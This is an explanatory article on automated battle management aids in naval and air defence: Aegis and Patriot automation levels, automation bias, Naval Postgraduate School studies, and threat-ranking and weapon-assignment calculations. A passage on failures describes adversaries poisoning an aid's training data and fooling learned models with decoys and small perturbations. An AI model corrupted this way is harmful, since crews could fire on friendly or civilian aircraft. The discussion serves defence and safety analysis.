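# Automated battle management aids in naval and air defence: what they offer operators and what has gone wrong

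## What a battle management aid is and who uses it

A battle management aid is software that helps the crew of a warship or an air-defence unit identify what their sensors detect, rank the threats and choose a response. The aid recommends a response, and a person decides whether to follow it, either at the time or through a rule set beforehand. Such software is part of larger combat systems, and two American ones come up repeatedly in this subject. Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard system, combines radar, computers and weapon control and was first deployed in 1983. Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air and missile defence system, reached its first units in January 1984.

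The idea is some thirty years older than either. In 1955 Commander Irvin McNally, a US Navy radar specialist, set out in fifteen pages what became the Naval Tactical Data System (NTDS). As Boslaugh recounts in *McNally's Challenge, Conceptualizing the Naval Tactical Data System*, McNally wanted a computer on each ship to follow 1,000 tracks at once, later reduced to 250. (A track is the system's running record of one detected object's position, course, speed and presumed identity.) The computer would rank the hostile and unknown tracks by threat and recommend a gun, a missile or a fighter aircraft against the most threatening, but it "would not pull the firing key". NTDS began operating in the early 1960s, according to the Computer History Museum's *Managing the Threat*. In the 1980s the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, paid for expert systems, programs that store specialists' knowledge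 as if-then rules, to help naval commanders weigh their options. Interest is now in machine learning, where engineers supply examples and the program works out its own way of telling one thing from another.

### The combat information center

On a warship, the aid's users sit in the combat information center (CIC), the compartment where the crew follow the tactical picture and control weapons. Aircraft carriers have a combat direction center instead. *This is the TAO* (Okerman, 2019) describes the one aboard USS John C. Stennis as a cold, dark room in blue light behind locked doors. The crew learn about the world outside through screens, headsets and radio. The U.S. Navy's *Division Officer Training*, an undated course for junior officers from the NTDS era, lists fourteen sources of information for the CIC, including radar, sonar, intercepted radio and radar emissions, intelligence reports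 and weather forecasts.

Watchstanders, the crew members on duty at a station, divide up this flow. Radar operators detect and report contacts. An electronic-warfare operator watches for emissions from other people's radars, which can reveal the type of aircraft carrying them. An identification operator labels each track, under a tracking supervisor who is responsible for the accuracy of all the tracks. A weapons coordinator passes firing orders to the missile and gun teams, and an air intercept controller talks to the fighters. On Aegis ships, an anti-air warfare coordinator directs the air-defence operators in the room. Large screens show everyone the same map of symbols, and an operator at a console can select a symbol to read its course and speed as text.

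A ship's captain holds the authority to fire but usually delegates it, in writing, to the tactical action officer (TAO), who makes the main evaluation in the CIC and is responsible for defending the ship. The extent of this delegation varies from ship to ship. The U.S. Navy's *Battle Orders*, a training slide for captains, advises them to state in their standing orders how much latitude the TAO has and which responses they have planned in advance. A more junior watch officer runs the CIC during peacetime steaming, and the TAO takes over in wartime and whenever the crew go to battle stations. According to *Three Simulation Models of Naval Air Defense*, when several ships sail together, one air-defence commander coordinates them all, from surveillance to engagement, chiefly to protect a high-value ship such as a carrier.

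Sailors in the CIC made recommendations long before software did, and they still do. Under the U.S. Navy's *Navy Enlisted Occupational Standard for Operations Specialist (OS)* (2026), the enlisted sailors who run the radars and displays also interpret the tactical situation and make recommendations to their seniors. How well they do this varies. Calfee and Rowe's *Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense* describes a computer model of a CIC team, built for training, whose factors include skill, experience, fatigue, the number of aircraft and the weather. An automated aid does not tire, but it depends on the same sensors in the same weather.

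### One aircraft through the kill chain

An engagement is a sequence of actions that ends with an attack on a target. The military calls this sequence the kill chain. Robert Work, a former US Deputy Secretary of Defense, gives this definition in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) and traces how the armed services automated the kill chain piece by piece. Suppose a destroyer's radar picks up an unidentified aircraft 150 miles away, heading for the ship.

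The first job is to turn radar returns into a track. In the early NTDS, an operator did this by hand, picking out each blip on the screen and sending its coordinates to the computer. In Aegis, the computers merge data from several sensors into a single track file, as Watermolen (2025) explains in *The shield of the fleet*, an article from the Navy's engineering centre at Dahlgren. If the radar detects an aircraft on one bearing and the electronic-warfare receiver picks up a fighter's radar on nearly the same bearing, the software has to decide whether both reports come from the same aircraft. Mistakes can make an airliner appear to carry a fighter's radar, or make one aircraft appear on the screen as two.

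Other ships and aircraft may already be tracking the same contact, and they share their tracks over Link 16, the data network that American and allied forces use. Members take turns transmitting in time slots of under eight milliseconds, broadcasting their position, their identity and the tracks from their sensors. The signal hops between frequencies to make jamming harder. The receiving computer adds these tracks to its own picture. McNally had planned an automatic link of this general kind for NTDS. He saw that each ship's computer needs the ship's exact position as it moves, because an error in that position would misplace every track the ship sends to the others.

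Next the crew need to know whose aircraft it is. The quickest test is IFF, identification friend or foe. The ship transmits a coded radio challenge, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft answers with a code that appears beside the contact on the radar display. This reply can go a long way towards confirming a friend. Airliners also carry transponders and answer the civil version of the challenge, usually with their altitude and a number from air traffic control, but a military aircraft can send the same reply. IFF cannot prove that an aircraft is hostile. The air-warfare lesson in the U.S. Navy's *Division Officer Training* warns that an aircraft which does not answer may be hostile, neutral, or friendly with a broken transponder.

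Crews still have to decide what to do about a contact that does not answer. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes a 1991 Navy training manual that told officers to send as many aircraft as possible to look at such a contact and, if time was short, to assume that it was an enemy. Officers short of time would therefore treat the contact as an enemy without any more evidence. Software can quickly add evidence by comparing the contact's position, course, speed and emissions with preset criteria, and can then suggest labelling it friend, unknown or hostile.

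The aid then ranks the contact against all the others, using factors such as distance, speed and heading, and may propose a course of action. The crew can fire a missile, but they can also warn the pilot by radio, send a fighter to look, turn the ship or jam the aircraft's radar. McNally's displays were to draw a line on the screen between each target and the weapon assigned to it, and to let the intercept controller try out several routes for a fighter before choosing one.

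If the TAO decides to fire, an operator selects the weapon, and the software calculates the timing, the intercept point and the firing settings. Radar guides the missile. Afterwards the crew judge whether it hit and whether to fire again. Watermolen writes that Aegis compresses the sequence from detection to engagement into seconds, which is a fair description of the computing. But radio warnings and sending a fighter to look take minutes, and the crew resolve most of their doubt about an aircraft's identity in that time.

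### Approval and veto

Software can do varying amounts of this work, and the usual scale runs from showing data to acting unless someone intervenes. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, defines the standard terms in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Under in-the-loop control, people keep selected key functions and make all or most of the decisions. Under on-the-loop, or supervisory, control, the system runs by itself while an operator sets goals, watches and steps in when necessary. Under full autonomy, people have no means to intervene.

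Aegis and Patriot each offer several levels of automation. In Aegis, a "doctrine" is a set of conditions that the crew switch on in the computer. SM stands for Standard Missile, the ship's main air-defence weapon. The table follows the comparison by Kahn and colleagues, who relied on public documents from 1987, 1991 and 2003, so today's software may differ in detail.

| What the software does | What the operator does | Aegis | Patriot |
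|---|---|---|---|
| Shows each track and its data | Decides the identity of each track | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Assigns identities by preset criteria | Checks and corrects them | IFF and identification doctrines | Automatic identification mode |
| Picks out threatening tracks and alerts the crew | Orders each engagement | Auto SM doctrine | Semiautomatic engagement mode |
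| Fires at tracks that meet set parameters | Can halt the engagement | Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement mode |

The important change is between the third row, where the operator must approve each shot, and the fourth, where the operator can only veto it. If the operator does nothing, because of doubt, distraction or lack of time, a system that needs approval will not fire, but one that allows only a veto will. A sea-skimming missile that comes over the horizon 25 kilometres away at twice the speed of sound will arrive in less than forty seconds, and a crew that must approve each shot could lose the ship by hesitating. If the target is actually an airliner or a friendly jet, hesitating to use a veto could kill the people aboard.

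This is why both systems have an automatic mode and why both services treat it as a risk. Hawley writes that engaging a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for humans to take part directly. He also reports that when Patriot entered service, the Army's guidance was not to use the automatic mode. Patriot's engagement logic came from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in air crowded with other traffic, where misidentification is more likely. Hawley's main complaint is that the mode is nearly all or nothing and gives operators few points at which to influence the engagement.

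Work distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by when a person makes the choice. A person picks a semi-autonomous weapon's target before activating it, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its own target after a person activates it. On that account, an officer still exercises judgement in Auto-Special, but does so earlier, when setting the parameters without having seen the particular aircraft. Work adds that Aegis and Patriot can both return quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are flying nearby.

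American policy requires neither arrangement. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that there is no human-in-the-loop rule, although officials and commentators often cite one.

The ladder is limited because it records only what the operator is supposed to do. Hawley, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, argues that a semi-automatic system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. The low rungs can also involve decisions that are easy to overlook. For example, Aegis has a drop-track doctrine that removes tracks from the display, without the crew's approval, when they match the criteria for false ones, such as echoes from bad weather. No weapon fires, but the software still determines what the crew sees.

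### Rules, learned models and language models

The modes in the table all date from when these aids worked by rules, and rule-based aids have been in service for decades. A rule might mark as suspect any aircraft that flies inside a given area, above a given speed, without an IFF reply. An officer can read the rule, see why a track received its label and change the threshold. The rules cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations, a weakness Hawley calls brittleness. Operators must then handle these situations themselves, if they have the time and expertise.

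The behaviour of a machine-learning aid depends on numerical weights adjusted during training, so there is no such list to read. The aid may fail without any outward sign when inputs differ from its training examples. Machine learning entered naval systems first through their sensors. Watermolen reports that it now helps Aegis radars filter out environmental noise, which is useful against small drones. Work on later stages of the kill chain is less mature. A project sheet from Navy STP, a programme that moves small companies' research into the fleet, describes a monitoring agent for Aegis that uses deep neural networks and is rewarded in training for accomplishing the mission. It is meant to help watchstanders keep track of a picture that they now have to interpret by hand.

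Language models would present the advice as text. European Security & Defence's *Command, Control, and Confidence* (2025) describes a fictional "CommandGPT" that recommends a route past submarines and mines in plain sentences, with an option to review its reasoning. An explanation in fluent prose would be easier for a tired officer to follow than a column of scores, but it may not match the computation that produced the recommendation.

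### Trusting too much and too little

Over-reliance means trusting an aid more than its accuracy in the situation warrants. A degree of trust that suits an empty ocean may be far too high beside a busy air route. Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automation, and Kahn and colleagues separate two errors that come from it. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. For example, the aid labels a returning helicopter hostile because the helicopter's transponder has failed, and the watchstander accepts the label although the pilot reported in by radio a minute earlier. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert. For example, the aid filters out a small drone as clutter, and an operator who noticed it faintly on the raw radar does not act on it.

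Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject correct automated advice. For example, an operator who has seen the aid misclassify a flock of birds as a drone may later dismiss a correct alert about a real drone.

Whether a crew tends to trust or overrule the computer depends partly on its service's training. Kahn and colleagues found that the Army and the Navy took opposite approaches to two very similar systems. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics said the training emphasised rote drills at the expense of judgement. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify a track, which they could do by hand even with the automatic functions on, and its manuals warned them that the IFF equipment might be faulty. The Navy's training better protects a crew against wrong advice from the computer, but it also gives them more practice in overruling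 advice that is right.

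## The Naval Postgraduate School's case for AI aids, 2018–2022

The fullest public argument that the US Navy needs AI aids comes from the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, which teaches officers and civilian engineers. Bonnie Johnson, a systems engineer who had researched decision aids for defence contractors before she joined the school, led most of the work, which grew out of a project to define battle management aids. In *Battle Management Aids*, Johnson (2017) had already named the problems she wanted to solve: faster warfare, more numerous and more capable threats, and an overload of data from new sensors and networks.

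The Navy staff's information warfare directorate, N2/N6, then sponsored a study that ran from October 2018 to October 2019. The study's summary, *Leveraging AI in Support of Decision Superiority* (Johnson, 2019), argues that shorter decision cycles, more data and more systems to manage are overwhelming crews. Johnson also wrote a magazine article with William Treadway, the directorate's contact for the study. *Artificial Intelligence* (Johnson and Treadway, 2019) proposes using AI to fuse data, generate options and predict the effects of each option. The office that sponsored the study therefore also helped to argue its case in public, which is common in military research but is a good reason to look closely at what the studies measured.

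### Seconds between the horizon and the ship

Time is shortest when a missile flies just above the waves. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides a low missile until it is close. The distance in kilometres at which a ship's radar can first see it, with heights in metres, is about

4.12 × (√antenna height + √target height).

For an antenna 16 metres above the water and a missile at 5 metres, this comes to 4.12 × (4 + 2.24), or about 26 km. A missile at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 86 seconds, and one at 900 metres per second covers it in 29. Real missiles fly at roughly these speeds. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020), a student project that Johnson supervised, lists the Russian Kalibr at about 270 metres per second and the Moskit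 at about 1,030.

The crew can spend only part of this time deciding. Suppose the radar needs 5 seconds to detect the missile and form a track, the crew need 10 seconds to identify it, and the TAO and weapons operator need another 10 to decide and fire. Suppose also that the interceptor flies at 1,200 metres per second, the speed Jones and colleagues give for the Navy's Standard Missile 2. The step times are round guesses, and the speed is generous because a real interceptor starts from rest. The last column shows the effect of software that identifies the missile in one second.

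| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s | 900 m/s, software identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from horizon to ship | 86 s | 29 s | 29 s |
| Detect and track | 5 s | 5 s | 5 s |
| Identify | 10 s | 10 s | 1 s |
| Decide and fire | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| Missile's distance when the ship fires | 18.2 km | 3.2 km | 11.3 km |
| Interceptor's flight | 12 s | 1.5 s | 5 s |
| Distance of the intercept from the ship | 14.6 km | 1.8 km | 6.5 km |
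| Time left if the interceptor misses | 49 s | 2 s | 7 s |

If the first interceptor misses the slow missile, the crew have time to see that and fire another. The fast missile is only 3.2 km away when they fire, and a vertically launched interceptor has to climb, turn over and accelerate, so the crew would have to rely on jamming, decoys and the ship's close-in gun. Saving nine seconds on identification moves the intercept out to 6.5 km and gives the interceptor a chance of hitting the missile.

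A preset rule could also save those nine seconds. Hardly any friendly or civilian aircraft fly at 900 metres per second just above the sea, so a rule based on speed and height would identify this missile well, and Aegis already has an automatic mode that works this way. Jones and colleagues note that fast missiles are easier to identify than slower aircraft, which crews can confuse with commercial traffic. Radar can also detect an airliner at cruising height from much further away. At the 310 km detection range they give for the Aegis radar, an airliner flying at 250 metres per second would be about 21 minutes away. The crew would have to decide well before it arrived, but they would have minutes rather than seconds. The shortest timelines are therefore a strong argument for automation but a weaker one for machine learning, which is more useful when a contact is ambiguous.

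### A simulated kill chain

Jones and colleagues studied how much of the kill chain would have to be automated as threats get faster. They divided the chain into 17 decisions and used a standard ten-level scale of automation, from level 1, where a person decides everything, to level 10, where the computer does. They rated how dangerous a software mistake would be in each decision. Collecting sensor data carried little risk, so they gave it level 10. The two riskiest decisions were choosing how to attack and checking whether friendly forces were too close. They gave these level 3, where the software offers options and a person chooses.

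They first tested these settings against a Chinese DF-21D ballistic missile that would arrive in 9.72 minutes. In all 1,000 runs of the simulation, the missile struck while the crew were still choosing how to attack. The team then raised the level of automation for six decisions, including the two riskiest, and the defence won every run, in 8.08 minutes on average. They set all 17 decisions to level 10 against a hypersonic missile arriving in 1.51 minutes, and the defence won 835 of 1,000 runs.

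The amount of human control that the team thought prudent was too slow, and the defence succeeded only after they handed more of the most dangerous decisions to software. This is less troubling than it seems, because the team had no measurements of how long people take and based the simulated crew's speed on the flight time of a slow drone. The drone would take 58.65 minutes to arrive. The team assumed that a crew could deal with it unaided and divided the time by 17, which gave each human decision about three and a half minutes. For full automation, they divided the fastest threat's 1.51 minutes by 17 and got about five seconds.

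The same circularity explains the project's finding that the defence could defeat the fastest missile only with time savings above about 97%, since the ratio of 1.51 to 58.65 minutes already implies a saving of 97.4%. The model also made the defence look better than it would be by assuming a single missile on a straight path, sensors that always detected it and interceptors that always hit. It allowed about six seconds in total for delays in sensors, networks and weapons. Some of the inputs for the DF-21D also conflict. The team list its range as 12,000 km, but at the speed they list it would travel only 2,000 km in 9.72 minutes.

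A Navy planner can use the simulation to find out which decisions use up the time, but only with real timings as input. Jones and colleagues put measuring how long human decisions take first on their list of future work.

### More data and more screens

The school's case for using software to manage sensor data is sound, because the work of matching contacts grows faster than the number of contacts. If a ship's radar and its electronic-warfare receiver each report 20 contacts, there are 400 possible pairs to check for a match. If each reports 100, there are 10,000. Software can compare these pairs much faster than a watchstander can, and it can keep doing so while the watchstander talks on the radio.

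However, extra data do not always add knowledge. Johnson's 2019 study describes the information that reaches crews as often incomplete and sometimes badly wrong. If two ships share a track with the wrong identity, their crews cannot treat the match between their screens as independent confirmation. In *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids*, Johnson (2022) told a workshop on AI safety that the volume of data also makes the aid harder to build. Engineers have to find training examples that represent the variety of inputs, including faulty ones.

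*Modeling of Cognitive Loading aboard Naval Surface Combatants* (Iversen and DiVita, 2019), from a Navy laboratory in San Diego, gives the best description of the third pressure, the number of systems a TAO has to follow at once. Aegis has its own terminal, talk within the ship comes through a handset, messages from the battle group arrive in a chat program and over a radio channel, and other command data sit in several web sessions. These sources are not integrated, so the TAO has to combine them mentally. For example, a chat message explaining why an aircraft is off its planned route will not appear beside the aircraft's symbol on the Aegis display.

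Iversen and DiVita blame the way the Navy buys its equipment. One directorate, N9, handles ships and weapons, and another, N2/N6, handles command and communication systems. Engineers designed the displays in a hurry, after they had finished the hardware and software. A cheaper remedy than AI would be to put the chat message, the radio report and the track on one well-designed screen. Iversen and DiVita expect that better integration alone would bring faster and better decisions. An AI aid with its own display would give the TAO one more thing to watch.

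They also explain why nobody can say precisely how overloaded crews are. Fleet exercises usually involve one or two threats at a time, whereas a capable enemy might send five or six aircraft or missiles together. Practice targets do not fly like real threats, and the Navy had no system for recording how crews performed. Iversen and DiVita wanted tens to hundreds of data points to plot performance against the severity of an attack, but exercises supplied only one or two a year. The Navy relied instead on experts' estimates of how hard each task was, which Iversen and DiVita call "guesstimates". Their own graph, which shows performance collapsing under a heavier attack, is a concept sketch.

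### What the aids would recommend

By 2019 most of the effort in this field had gone into showing crews what was happening around them. Johnson wanted aids that would also propose responses. Better identification of contacts comes first in her design, because a plan to attack the wrong aircraft is worse than no plan. The aid would then generate courses of action for several ships together, rank them and predict the consequences of each.

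If three destroyers are protecting a carrier against six missiles, and each missile needs one ship to engage it, there are 3 to the power of 6, or 729, ways to assign the ships. If each ship can also choose between two weapons, there are 46,656. The nearest ship may have the best shot but few interceptors left, and two crews acting separately may both fire at the same missile and leave another unengaged. An aid could compare whole plans and show the TAO the best few, using a formula that weighs the chance of each hit against the danger of each missile.

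The best immediate plan may leave a ship worse off later, for example if it fires its last long-range interceptors at the first wave of an attack and has none for the second. Johnson therefore proposed near-real-time wargaming, in which the software plays out each option, including the enemy's likely reply, before it recommends one. *Game Theory and Prescriptive Analytics for Naval Wargaming Battle Management Aids* (Johnson, Green and colleagues, 2022), also sponsored by N2/N6, developed the idea into three uses. The software could referee a table-top wargame or play the enemy in it. It could help staff compare plans before an operation, when they have hours to read the results. In battle, it could recommend courses of action that account for second-order and third-order effects, which are the later consequences that follow from an action's immediate ones.

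Using wargaming in battle is the hardest of these. Each further move by the enemy multiplies the number of possible futures to compare, and each future depends on guesses about what the enemy has and intends. A staff planning an operation can question those guesses, but a TAO with 29 seconds could only accept the first option on the list or ignore it. Wargaming suits slower decisions, such as whether to move a ship or send a fighter to look at a contact, when the crew still has time to read the reasons for a recommendation.

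The software would be spread across the force. Johnson's doctoral thesis had developed a theory of an "engineered complex adaptive system of systems", in which many separate systems adjust to their surroundings and to one another. Each system would contain an intelligent agent, a program that shares data with the other agents and works out options with them. If one ship sank, the rest could carry on planning. But agents that cannot communicate may recommend conflicting plans, and an enemy will try to jam their links. Jones and colleagues found that even their simpler design depended heavily on the network, and that a failure in an early component would stop every later step.

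In her summary, Johnson gives the validation of this theory as the study's main finding and predicts that the framework will lead to "naval decision superiority". Her methods were a literature review, grounded theory (building a theory out of patterns in collected material), and modelling and simulation. Several master's students contributed theses on subjects such as AI methods and data architecture. These methods can test whether a design is coherent and covers the known tasks. But the summary reports no experiment with crews, so the study cannot establish whether a crew would decide faster or better with the aid than without it, or how people would behave when they were tired, frightened or unsure whether to believe the screen. Johnson lists the effects of inaccurate data and of decision time as subjects for further research. Later trials by the Royal Navy and the US Air Force measured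 how much time AI aids save.

### Which method for which function

Six of the school's students (Burns, Collier and colleagues, 2021) asked which kinds of AI would suit which parts of the kill chain. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Methods for Use in Kill Chain Functions* opens with four accidents that illustrate how hard naval decisions are. Three were navigation failures: two collisions and a grounding. Only the fourth, in which USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988, involved a decision to fire. The students and their advisers published a shorter account in 2023.

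*Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, the version published by Johnson, Green and colleagues, divides the kill chain into 28 functions, from first detection to final evaluation, and considers eight methods for each. The team asked what kind of output the function needs (a number, a category, a grouping or a rule), what kind of training data exist, how explainable the method must be, and how many input variables there are. On each of these four questions, a method scored +1 if it suited the function well, 0 if it was adequate and −1 if it was unsuitable, so the total could range from −4 to +4.

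One function was confirming whether a weapon had hit its target. The team decided that grouping similar data would help, that an explanation was mandatory and that there were few inputs. Clustering, which does this kind of grouping, scored the full 4. Neural networks scored −1 because they need training and are hard to explain.

The final map included only four of the eight methods. Clustering ranked first for 11 of the 28 functions, mostly detecting and following objects. Association, which searches large data sets for if-then rules, ranked first for 7, including checking the rules of engagement. Linear regression, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of inputs, ranked first for 6, including ranking threats by urgency. For the remaining 4, which included identifying a target and selecting an attack, association tied with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into the probability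 of a category. Neural networks did not rank first for any function, although Johnson and colleagues describe them as able to find hidden patterns in raw data.

All four methods are simple and old by the standards of the field. Officers could inspect the weights in a regression much as they can now read a rule in Aegis. If the map is right, the Navy could get much of what it wants without the opaque models that cause most concern about trust.

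The team describe their scores as subjective, and they did not train the methods on naval data to see which made fewer mistakes. A method that is easy to explain but often wrong would still score well. Some functions on the list may not need machine learning. The time before a missile arrives is its distance divided by its speed, and lawyers and commanders write the rules of engagement, so software does not have to learn them from data. The team also acknowledge that matching one method to each function assumes a particular design. The school's safety study, finished the same year, concluded that a real aid would need a more complex combination of methods.

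### Failures, deception and remedies

That safety study had a different sponsor, N9, the directorate for ships and weapons. Johnson analysed the problem as a whole, and students examined trust, decision risk, data management and air defence in separate projects. The group had spent four years arguing for AI aids, but in *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions*, Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2021) conclude that AI in weapons decisions introduces "new and potentially dangerous" types of safety risk, with causes that engineers may find hard to detect, predict or prevent.

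They trace the danger first to the software, which learns from the data it receives and may behave in ways its designers did not intend. Some future systems may go on learning at sea, so the aid a crew uses in its sixth month of deployment would differ from the one the Navy tested. The training data are another cause. If the examples include few broken transponders, the aid may treat a missing signal as stronger evidence of hostility than it is. A model can also be overfit, meaning that it matches its training examples so closely that it handles new cases badly. The last cause is that operators may trust the aid more or less than they should.

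These causes would give the crew a biased, skewed or uncertain recommendation. For example, the aid may rank a harmless aircraft first. CNA (2019), a research organisation that studied AI safety for the Navy, separates the technical risks of AI in general from the risks of using it for autonomy and decision aids. The Navy needs help from industry and universities with the technical risks. An overfit model is a technical fault, but how the Navy uses the model determines whether a TAO has time to notice its mistake.

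An adversary can also cause failures on purpose. Johnson's group considers an enemy who jams an aid, reads its data, corrupts its results or takes control of it. The enemy can also start before the aid goes to sea. The group warns that an adversary may slip false examples into the training data to mislead the model, which is called data poisoning. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the policy think tank IAPS, warns that poisoning can teach a model subtly wrong behaviour that is difficult to detect afterwards. The adversary may not even need to break into a computer. Suppose the Navy trains an aid on recordings of foreign aircraft near its ships. If a country flies its bombers along an airliner's route for a year, with civil transponder codes, and never attacks, the aid may learn that aircraft on that route are harmless.

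The enemy can also deceive a finished aid by feeding it misleading inputs, such as a decoy that returns the radar echo of a larger aircraft. Navies have used decoys for generations, and people fall for them too. Learned models have a further weakness, because a change to an input that is too small for a person to notice can alter their answer. A 2022 article in Proceedings, the US Naval Institute's magazine, calls modern machine learning "distinctly vulnerable to deception and perturbation" and warns that adding a human to the team is a less reliable cure than it seems. The watchstander may see only the aid's label, with no raw data to check it against.

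Johnson and colleagues sort the remedies into four kinds. The first is an inherently safe design, such as an aid with no connection to the firing circuit. The second is a safety reserve, or extra margin, such as requiring more certainty than tests suggest is needed before the aid may label an aircraft hostile. The third is a safe fail, which limits the damage when something breaks. For example, an aid that receives inputs unlike its training data could withdraw its recommendation and show the crew the raw tracks. The fourth is procedural safeguards during operations, such as a rule that a second watchstander must check an identity without looking at the aid's answer. The group recommends further research on all four, since each must fit the particular system.

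The need for speed makes these remedies harder to use. Even Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, a student project on the safety of air-defence aids, start from the premise that a faster response is critical to winning. A second watchstander's check and a return to manual control both take seconds. Johnson and colleagues propose that people weigh the options when there is time and that the software take over more of the decision when there isn't. This is reasonable against a sea-skimming missile, which is easy to identify. But the attacker chooses how fast to attack, and can therefore force the defence into its automatic mode when a deception is ready and the crew have no time to catch it.

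## How an aid ranks threats and assigns weapons

An aid's recommendation comes from two calculations. Threat evaluation scores each track by how dangerous it appears, and weapon assignment decides which weapon should engage which track. Engineers have long treated the two as a pair. *A Novel Two-Staged Decision Support based Threat Evaluation and Weapon Assignment Algorithm* (Naeem, Masood and colleagues, 2009) describes threat evaluation as setting the order for dealing with threats and weapon assignment as choosing the weapon for each.

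### Scoring the tracks

Threat evaluation estimates whether an aircraft could do harm and whether it intends to. In the scheme that Naeem and colleagues use, the aircraft's type, speed and weapons indicate its capability, while its heading, altitude and speed help indicate its intent.

One of these cues is the closest point of approach, the shortest distance at which a contact will pass the ship if neither changes course or speed. An aircraft that is 40 km from a stationary ship and heading 5 degrees off the direct line will pass 40 × sin 5°, or about 3.5 km, from the ship. If its heading is 30 degrees off, it will pass 20 km away, and the aid will give it a lower threat score. The aircraft can turn at any moment, so the aid has to keep recalculating. Naeem and colleagues criticise most estimates of arrival time for assuming constant speed.

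Deciding how much weight each cue deserves is harder. Liebhaber and Feher, in *Air Threat Assessment* (2002), summarise studies of US Navy sailors who had averaged three and a half years at sea in air-defence jobs on Aegis ships. The sailors used 18 cues in all, but typically only 6 to 13 for any one aircraft. The six most important were, in order, where the aircraft had come from, its IFF reply, intelligence reports, its altitude, its distance from a civil air route and its radar emissions. Speed was not among the six, but near a coast a speed of 250 knots still added 0.2 to an aircraft's threat rating, and 500 knots added 1.8.

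The sailors first guessed what kind of aircraft they were looking at, which gave them a starting rating and a set of expectations, and then checked the cues against those expectations rather than simply adding up the evidence. Liebhaber and Feher turned this into a rule-based program. Suppose the program is treating a track as an airliner, which should fly above 20,000 feet. If all six main cues fit, the program stops checking and the rating stays low. If the aircraft is at 10,000 feet, the program lowers its measure of how well the track fits the airliner pattern and checks the remaining cues.

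The program's ratings correlated with those of 17 experienced sailors at 0.71 and fell within the range of the sailors' disagreements. That is a fair result, but the reported significance level implies that the comparison covered only about ten aircraft. The comparison also measured agreement with experts, who can be wrong. When a cue did not fit, the sailors explained it away in about 36% of cases, for example by supposing that a low airliner was coming in to land. Liebhaber and Feher found no sign that the sailors ever dropped their first guess and started again. A program that copies experts may copy this habit.

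Air-defence officers told Liebhaber and Feher that they wanted threat ratings shown as high, medium or low rather than as numbers, because a number implied precision that a subjective judgement does not have. A display can use those labels, but the aid still needs numerical ratings to calculate which weapons to assign.

### Three interceptors and two threats

The standard form of weapon assignment gives each threat a value, meaning the loss to the defence if that threat gets through. It then looks for the plan that leaves the smallest expected loss:

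Σᵢ vᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)

Here vᵢ is the value of threat i, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that weapon j destroys it. Π multiplies the miss probabilities of all the weapons assigned to that threat, and Σ adds the results over all the threats. The formula is decades old but still in use; Norkin (2026) starts from it in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*.

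Suppose a ship has three interceptors, each with a 0.7 probability of destroying its target. Threat A has a value of 10 and threat B a value of 4.

| Interceptors on A | Interceptors on B | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 10 × 0.027 + 4 | 4.27 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 × 0.09 + 4 × 0.3 | 2.10 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.09 | 3.36 |
| 0 | 3 | 10 + 4 × 0.027 | 10.11 |

The best plan fires two interceptors at A and one at B, because each further shot at the same target achieves less than the one before. The first shot at A saves 7, the second 2.1 and the third only 0.63, whereas the first shot at B saves 2.8. A crew concentrating on the more dangerous threat might well fire all three at A, which would double the expected loss.

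Norkin describes several variations that change the answer. One adds a penalty for each weapon fired. If the ship may need its interceptors later and values each at 2.5, the third shot is no longer worth taking, because it saves only 2.1. Another limits the risk from a particular threat. If the commander insists that A must have less than a 5% chance of getting through, all three interceptors have to go to A, leaving none for B. Someone has to choose these numbers before the battle, and the choice affects the assignment as much as the arithmetic does.

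The formula also assumes that each interceptor's chance of missing is independent of the others'. If a decoy fools the first interceptor fired at A, it will probably fool a second of the same type. In the worst case the second shot adds nothing, and the expected loss from A is 3 instead of 0.9. The kill probabilities are uncertain too, and *PoKER* (2026) uses machine learning to estimate them for air-to-air missiles. In the example, firing two at A and one at B is still best even if the true probability is 0.5, although the expected loss rises from 2.1 to 4.5. Firing all three at A becomes better only if the probability is below about 0.37.

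### When B may be a friend

So far both tracks have been hostile by assumption. Suppose now that B might be a friendly aircraft, that hitting a friend costs 20, and that p is the probability that B is hostile. One interceptor fired at B saves 0.7 × 4 if B is hostile and costs 0.7 × 20 if it is friendly. Firing is therefore better than holding the interceptor back only if

4p > 20 × (1 − p), which means p > 20/24, or 5/6.

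The kill probability cancels out, so a better missile does not make the shot any more justified. The threshold depends only on how bad it is to hit a friend compared with letting an enemy through. If the harm of hitting a friend is set at 200 instead of 20, the crew need to be 98% sure the target is an enemy.

In the example, the third interceptor could instead be fired at A, which would save 0.63. This alternative raises the threshold to about 87%. The next table compares the two plans, including the harm from hitting a friend.

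| Probability that B is hostile | Two on A, one on B | Three on A |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.10 | 4.27 |
| 95% | 2.74 | 4.07 |
| 87% | 3.76 | 3.75 |
| 60% | 7.22 | 2.67 |
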